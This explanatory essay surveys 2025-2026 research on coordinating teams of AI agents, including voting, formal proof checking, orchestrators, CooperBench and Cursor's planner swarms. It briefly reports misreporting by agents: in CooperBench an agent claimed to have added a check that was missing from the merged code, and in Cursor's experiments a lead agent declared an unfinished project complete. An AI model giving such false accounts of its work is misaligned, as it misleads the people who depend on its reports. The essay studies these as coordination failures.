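Eight of the nine false claims that got through did so because judges overlooked missing evidence. One was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review made clear that they were adults, but the details were scattered over several paragraphs, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters in reply. True claims had a similar problem, because a reviewer can praise a film for a whole paragraph without writing any single sentence that proves they liked it.

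### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had far more success with AI agents that each made a single move. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models of the time, working alone, had failed beyond five or six disks, or a few dozen moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly when the researchers started a new agent for each one.

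Each agent received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The agent then returned its move and the new position for the next agent.

Several agents worked on each step, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. A program threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, including any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner must lead by *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

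1 / (1 + *r*ᵏ)ˢ, where *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If *p* is 0.99, agents without voting would make about 10,500 mistakes in a million steps. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of a perfect run is 34%, and with a lead of four it is 99%. Voting works as long as correct answers are more common than any particular wrong one at every step, so no agent has to identify the right answer.

The researchers divided the task themselves. They decided what counted as a step and how to choose each move, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could invent one. They knew the task completely, so their rule covered everything that could happen. Each agent could also learn everything it needed to know about the past from the position and the previous move, whereas a relay player might have had to read ten pages.

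### Mistakes that most voters share

The formula assumes agents are equally reliable at every step. In the million-move run, one step needed 18 votes because some agents misread which disk was on top of a stack. The right answer still won that vote, but the right answer doesn't always win.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested single-step agents with voting on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a single row have to change places. The agents again received a winning strategy. Agents using GPT-5.2 succeeded in 96% of runs with 16 checkers of each color, which takes 288 moves, but in none with 15, which takes only 255. At a few hard steps, more than half of the answers were wrong, often in the same way. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra checker when it copied a long row of blue checkers.

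More votes make such an answer more certain to win. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if voters share a source of error, adding voters cannot reduce the chance of a wrong majority below the chance that this source leaves each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Ought's judges had the same problem. Everyone who saw only the quotes about "kids" and "brats" lacked the same context, so asking a hundred more such judges would probably not have helped.

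Pushkin and Abbé solved the problem by having agents plan eight moves ahead when the first votes disagreed. Some agents planned from the current position and some from the one before, and they then voted on the next move in those plans. With this change, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 13 to 16 checkers of each color. A simpler check of the row's length might also have caught many of the mistakes. A program could have rejected rows with an extra checker, much as Meyerson and colleagues' program rejected positions with missing disks. That would have been enough wherever agents still got the row right some of the time.

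### Proofs that agents divide themselves

Both puzzles are very regular. Mathematical proofs are less regular, but agents now divide some of them with little help. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An agent may split a theorem into smaller claims only after showing in Lean that those claims together imply the theorem. Other agents can then prove the claims separately or split them again in the same way.

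This checks the division of the work before anyone starts on the parts, which Ought's trees of questions had no mechanical way to do. It would have rejected the hypothetical plan to raise YouTube's revenue by counting every view three times, because a higher view count doesn't imply more revenue. The system finished formally verifying three results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI system had left unfinished, one of which needed about a hundred intermediate claims. But the agents had an informal proof to follow, so they didn't have to work out the division from scratch.

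Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician meant. In a test on 143 problems, nearly all of the system's statements were valid Lean, but only 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. Agents therefore compare the main theorem, and any intermediate claims that look doubtful, with the original text, which again requires context.

A larger project had more trouble with meaning. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), 30,000 agents translated a mathematics textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean in a week, proving all 340 main theorems and definitions. The agents shared one body of code, and reviewing agents checked each contribution, but most agents each worked on one small part.

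Two agents had separately defined the same complicated operation, and both definitions were wrong. Other agents proved whatever followed from them. When a statement turned out to be false, they left notes and even counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem to the definitions. As with the bug in the 41-player relay, everyone built on something that nobody had the job of questioning. Gloeckle and colleagues paused the run a few times and had agents write in-depth reports on the whole project, and work resumed from those reports.

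### Known divisions, feedback and checks

A known division of the work helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. The agents in Checkers Jumping had one and still failed, even though the sequence was far shorter than in the Towers of Hanoi. Agents can also divide the work themselves. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents decide how to split up multiplications and vote on each split. With enough votes, the agents solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

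Whether splitting a task helps also depends on feedback between its parts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes research on processing a long text in pieces, which helps if a model's confusion grows fast enough with length and the pieces don't depend too much on each other. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found a similar pattern in longer tasks when they compared a single agent with teams of up to four, using three general methods of splitting the work. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single agent completed 77% of a set of command-line tasks and the teams completed 67% to 71%. On everyday tasks, the single agent scored 54 and the teams scored 53, 60 and 66, depending on the method.

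Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps of a task depend on each other. The best place to divide a task is where a single link joins two otherwise separate parts, and the programming tasks had few such places. A method that split tasks only at predicted single links raised the score on everyday tasks to 72, but still did slightly worse than the single agent on the command-line tasks. The researchers inferred the links from records of finished runs, so their explanation is less certain than the scores.

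But a lack of feedback can't be enough either, because Ought's judges never had to respond to each other and still misjudged many arguments. Whether good checks were available explains more of the results. Voting usually eliminated wrong moves in the Towers of Hanoi, and Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. The judges had no comparable check, only their own opinions of a few quotes.

It also matters what the check covers. The relay players had a perfect check on the final answer, but they couldn't use it to find which line was wrong. The textbook agents had a perfect check on each proof but not on the definitions the proofs used. For the city guide, a program could easily confirm that the two walks meet at the same flight of steps. Checking whether the twelve chapters together give a fair picture of the city is more like checking a claim about a film review, because the evidence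 is spread through the whole book.

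## When a central coordinator helps a team of AI agents

When no program can check a whole piece of work, a coordinator that reads all of it is the obvious substitute. Ju's simulation compared its orchestrator only with agents that couldn't communicate. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared orchestrators with two stronger alternatives, teams whose members could talk to each other and a single agent that did all the work.

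The study, which they revised in 2026, covers 260 configurations. Each combines one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five arrangements. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results over several rounds and combines them. The other agents talk only to the orchestrator.
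- In a decentralized team, all the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct conversation between the other agents.

All five arrangements had the same instructions, tools and reasoning budget. Hiring a second person gives a firm more hours of work, but here a second agent had to share the first one's budget, so the comparison shows the effect of dividing work without adding labor. The match was incomplete, though, since centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but used about three times as many tokens per success.

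### Where teams gained and where they lost

The table shows the relative change in performance between a single agent and the teams, averaged over the models. On financial analysis, for example, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralized teams 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
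| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which used command-line tasks, independent teams did 1.7% better than single agents, and centralized teams did 19.2% worse. That benchmark and the software benchmark had only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

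In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's filings while others looked at news and operations. This is close to Thompson's pooled pattern, for which he recommended rules rather than supervision. Independent teams succeeded about 55% of the time, so dividing the work produced about 20 of the 28 percentage points that centralized teams gained. Adding an orchestrator produced the other eight points, but centralized teams did only two points better than teams whose agents debated. The 80.8% gain is therefore mostly evidence that this work divides well, as Thompson would have expected.

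On web browsing, agents searching separately did much worse than a single agent, presumably because what one agent finds affects where the others should look. Thompson's remedy for such reciprocal work was mutual adjustment, and the decentralized teams did best, but they raised the success rate only from 31.8% to 34.7%.

Thompson's forecast was wrong for the planning task. The agents had to craft objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, and Thompson held that sequential work like this is best coordinated by a plan. Yet a centralized team, whose orchestrator assigned the steps, succeeded half as often as a single agent. Hybrid teams did best among the teams, but still performed 39.1% worse than the single agent.

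One task was to craft a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The best choice here was to give all the work to one agent. This is closer to Thompson's rule of keeping closely dependent jobs together in the smallest possible group than to his pairing of sequential work with planning. The smallest possible group is one agent, which can easily handle a three-step recipe.

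### Seventeen times the errors

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much errors grew in each kind of team. Relative to a baseline of 1 for a single agent, error growth was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. This looks like strong evidence for using an orchestrator that checks results before combining them.

These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the agents' transcripts. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed only 1.18 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the transcript measure no longer significantly predicted how well a team did.

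The independent teams were also a weak baseline, because nobody checked their answers against each other before combining them. In the million-move puzzle, voting caught most mistakes without any agent in charge. An orchestrator may still catch some that voting would miss, such as a failure to use information the team already has. The rate of such omissions was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized ones and 8.3% in centralized ones.

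### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their regression implies that the benefit of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

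The threshold is a rule of thumb at best. The 0.040 could plausibly be as low as −0.074 or as high as 0.155, which would move the threshold considerably. Decentralized teams gained on workplace tasks even though single agents scored well above the threshold, and centralized teams lost on command-line tasks even though single agents scored below it.

Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker under a stricter test that accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. In that test, the single agent's success rate still predicted how well teams did. But the threshold depends on extra agents helping less as that rate rises, and the evidence for that effect was only suggestive.

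The full regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so detailed measures of how the agents coordinated add very little predictive power.

The regression did better at choosing an arrangement. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for random guessing. But those configurations used the same six benchmarks, and the regression predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it hadn't seen, so someone who wants agents to write a city guide would still have to try several arrangements.

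### Two programmers and no manager

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can manage without a coordinator. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Software then merged the copies and tested both features.

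Across 652 tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features. In a test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be normal if each agent brought another feature, but if each feature had kept the 83% chance of success implied by the two-agent rate, the rates would have been 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

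Messaging each other helped the agents avoid changing the same lines, but didn't make them significantly more likely to succeed. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see that agent's copy of the code. Poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, caused the remaining 26%.

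The most common cause is a problem for Puranam and colleagues' account, in which people coordinate well if they have the information to predict each other. These agents often had that information and didn't use it.

The pairs that coordinated well usually divided the code by exact line numbers, confirmed the division to each other, or proposed a choice between two complete plans. Agents whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. A little early planning therefore seems to help, although agents that plan early may also be better at the rest of the task. The study compared pairs only with single agents, so it can't show whether a manager would have helped the pairs.

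### Cursor's planners and its discarded integrator

The developers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, tried adding managers. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how they got hundreds of agents to work on one program. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. A system without locks worked better, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

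The developers then separated the roles. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that in one version a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and a lead agent carried it out with a group of workers. This was too rigid, because the slowest worker held everyone up and the plan couldn't change in the meantime. When the developers gave the planning to the lead agent as well, it had too much to do. It stopped handing out tasks, did some of the work itself and reported that the project was finished when it wasn't. Galbraith's overloaded editor falls behind for the same reason.

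In the version they kept, a planner owns the whole project and can hand parts of it to other planners, which can do the same. Workers know only their own task, as microtask workers do, but they have a way to report exceptions. When they finish, they report to the planner that requested the task and include any concerns and surprises.

With this design, agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Fortune (2026) called the agents an "orchestra", but Lin later wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

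An early version also had an integrator, which checked the workers' changes and resolved conflicts between them. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so the developers removed it. In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. A Cursor engineer told the programmer Willison that most changes caused no conflict, because the system divided the work well.

Cursor published its next account on July 20, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), and by then the developers had changed their minds about having workers resolve conflicts. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers are "bad at" this because they either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts, and another intervenes when planners have recorded contradictory decisions.

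This brings back part of the integrator's job without the bottleneck, because the new agents handle only conflicts instead of every change. An editor who had to approve every page of the city guide would be much busier than one the writers called only when two of them wanted the same page.

The developers tested the new system against the old one by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using four combinations of models. After four hours, the new system's versions passed 73% to 85% of a large set of tests, and the old system's passed 11% to 77%. With one model, Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 conflicts before the developers paused it, while the new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours.

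Much of the improvement may have come from better division of the work. In the old Grok run, planners that had no information about each other built three separate packages for SQL, the language for querying databases. The new instructions required planners to keep each decision within one part of the project, much as Parnas advised programmers to confine each decision to one module.

But the developers had also changed the software that merges the code, added several kinds of review and given the agents a shared notebook, so the experiment can't show how much any one change helped. Both systems had planners, so the experiment also can't show how a flat team would have done with the same tools. The only evidence on that comes from the earlier flat teams, and Lin gives no test scores for them.

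### Less central ways to coordinate

A team of AI agents can use a central coordinator for only part of its work. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (October 2026), Peng, Lin and colleagues tested fifteen settings, from fully centralized to fully decentralized. In the intermediate settings, a program split each problem into parts and randomly sent each part either to a system with a central controller or to one whose agents decided among themselves what to do with it. The researchers varied the size of the parts and the share that went to each system.

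In five of six cases, the best setting was between the extremes. Peng and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that a mixture of the two systems works best. One of the winning settings sent every part to the decentralized system, and another sent almost every part to the centralized one. The second setting's accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 24.3% when the centralized system received the problem whole. Dividing the problem beforehand may explain much of the gain, which would be a point in favor of architects. None of the fifteen settings used a single agent, so the study can't show whether these problems needed a team.

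Another October study gave every agent some of a manager's duties. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), agents delegate work to each other without a central orchestrator. An agent that delegates a task stays responsible for it and has to monitor progress, check the evidence that the work is done, and find another agent if the first one fails.

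The system did better than ten others on two sets of office-style tasks. With GPT-5.4, it scored 72.8 on one set, compared with 66.5 for the best rival. Its score fell to 60.4 without the delegator's responsibility for supervising the work and to 50.4 without the accepting agent's responsibility for doing it, so the accepting agent's responsibility mattered more.

Agents in the rival systems often noticed failures but didn't fix them. In one, agents changed what they were doing after 95.0% of failures, but only 32.5% of those changes solved the problem or got around it. In the new system, 67.0% of such changes did. This suggests that whoever notices a problem also needs a clear duty to resolve it, which CooperBench's pairs lacked.

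The results favor local managers over the particular orchestrators in the comparison, which came from other research groups and differed in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues also split the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish the task alone. Their study therefore compares ways to coordinate work that people have already divided, but it does not test whether dividing the work was worthwhile.

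Many such differences may also be too small to detect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared five arrangements of the same model on 100 questions from a betting market, and no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper also repeats a criticism by Ao and colleagues that most studies can't separate the effect of better coordination from that of more information. These effects are hard to separate even in principle when the team has a manager, because part of a manager's job is to see more than the workers do.

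### How agents differ from employees

Organization theorists wrote about people who cost a lot to hire, stay for years and want different things. AI agents differ on all three points, so these theories may not apply to them.

Developers can add a hundred copies of a model at once, but every copy starts without any knowledge of the project. By the reasoning behind Brooks's law, this should slow the work, because almost every agent on the team is a newcomer. Cursor's shared notebook is an attempt to reduce that delay. Agents record anything unexpected in it, every new agent receives its index page, and a line limit keeps it short.

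Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Mixing models is one remedy, but Kim and colleagues found that it helped little on web browsing. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of the stronger model, and mixed teams without one scored only 2.0 points higher. Another remedy is to give copies of the same model different information. Cursor's developers had one reviewer read everything a worker had done, another only the result and another only the program's code. Together, the reviewers caught more than any one of them did alone.

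Lin thinks the main reason to divide work among agents is that each agent can usefully keep only a limited amount of text in view. A lone agent has to hold both the goal and the details, and on long jobs it loses track of one or the other. Planners that never write code can keep their attention on the goal. If Lin is right, an agent team gains less than a human team does from extra labor and more from having separate memories. This fits Simon's view that the limits of one mind shape organizations, though an agent's limits differ from a person's.

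Agents also have no careers to protect, which should remove one source of conflict. Yet Cursor's planners sometimes kept undoing each other's changes because each understood the project differently. As with the copies of Hugh, their tasks still depended on each other even though they shared the same interests. The lack of a career may even be a drawback, because a programmer who solves a hard problem may earn a promotion or a reputation, while the agents in Cursor's flat teams had no such reason to take on the hard parts.

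### Whether stronger models need less division

Most of the teams in these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. If the 45% threshold is even roughly right, better models should make teams unnecessary for many tasks, because a single agent will succeed often enough.

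Better models may also coordinate better. In CooperBench, the gap between pairs and single agents was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easier tasks, agents may have had more attention to spare for their partner. As models improve, more tasks become easy for them, so the gap could shrink. Nguyen and colleagues' results show no clear trend as models get stronger. On one set of office tasks, their system led the best rival by 18.7 points with a much weaker model but by only 6.3 with GPT-5.4. On the other set, the lead was larger with GPT-5.4 (7.5 points instead of 1.9).

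People also give stronger models bigger jobs. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days, for about $165,000. One copy working at the same pace would have needed nearly two years.

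Cursor's SQLite experiment included the same model, and a strong planner partly made up for poor coordination. With Fable 5 as the planner, even the old system eventually passed every test, but its database engine took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new system. Test scores alone would not have shown most of the difference between the systems, and the longer program would have been harder to maintain.

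Cost is another reason to keep dividing work. Building the database cost $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model did the rest, and $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role. Both versions eventually passed all the tests. According to Lin, only a few decisions in a large project need the best model, and cheaper models can follow its detailed instructions. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for web browsing, where strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a manual can specify a database in detail, but a planner can't tell a searcher how to interpret pages that nobody has read yet.

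Cursor's experiment doesn't show whether one strong agent could have built the database alone. The developers ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but graded those runs only informally. Lin also describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output, so "on their own" probably means one model filled every role. According to The Decoder, the Opus run cost $5,153 and the Fable run cost $20,057. At those prices, a developer might divide the work even if a single strong agent could do all of it.
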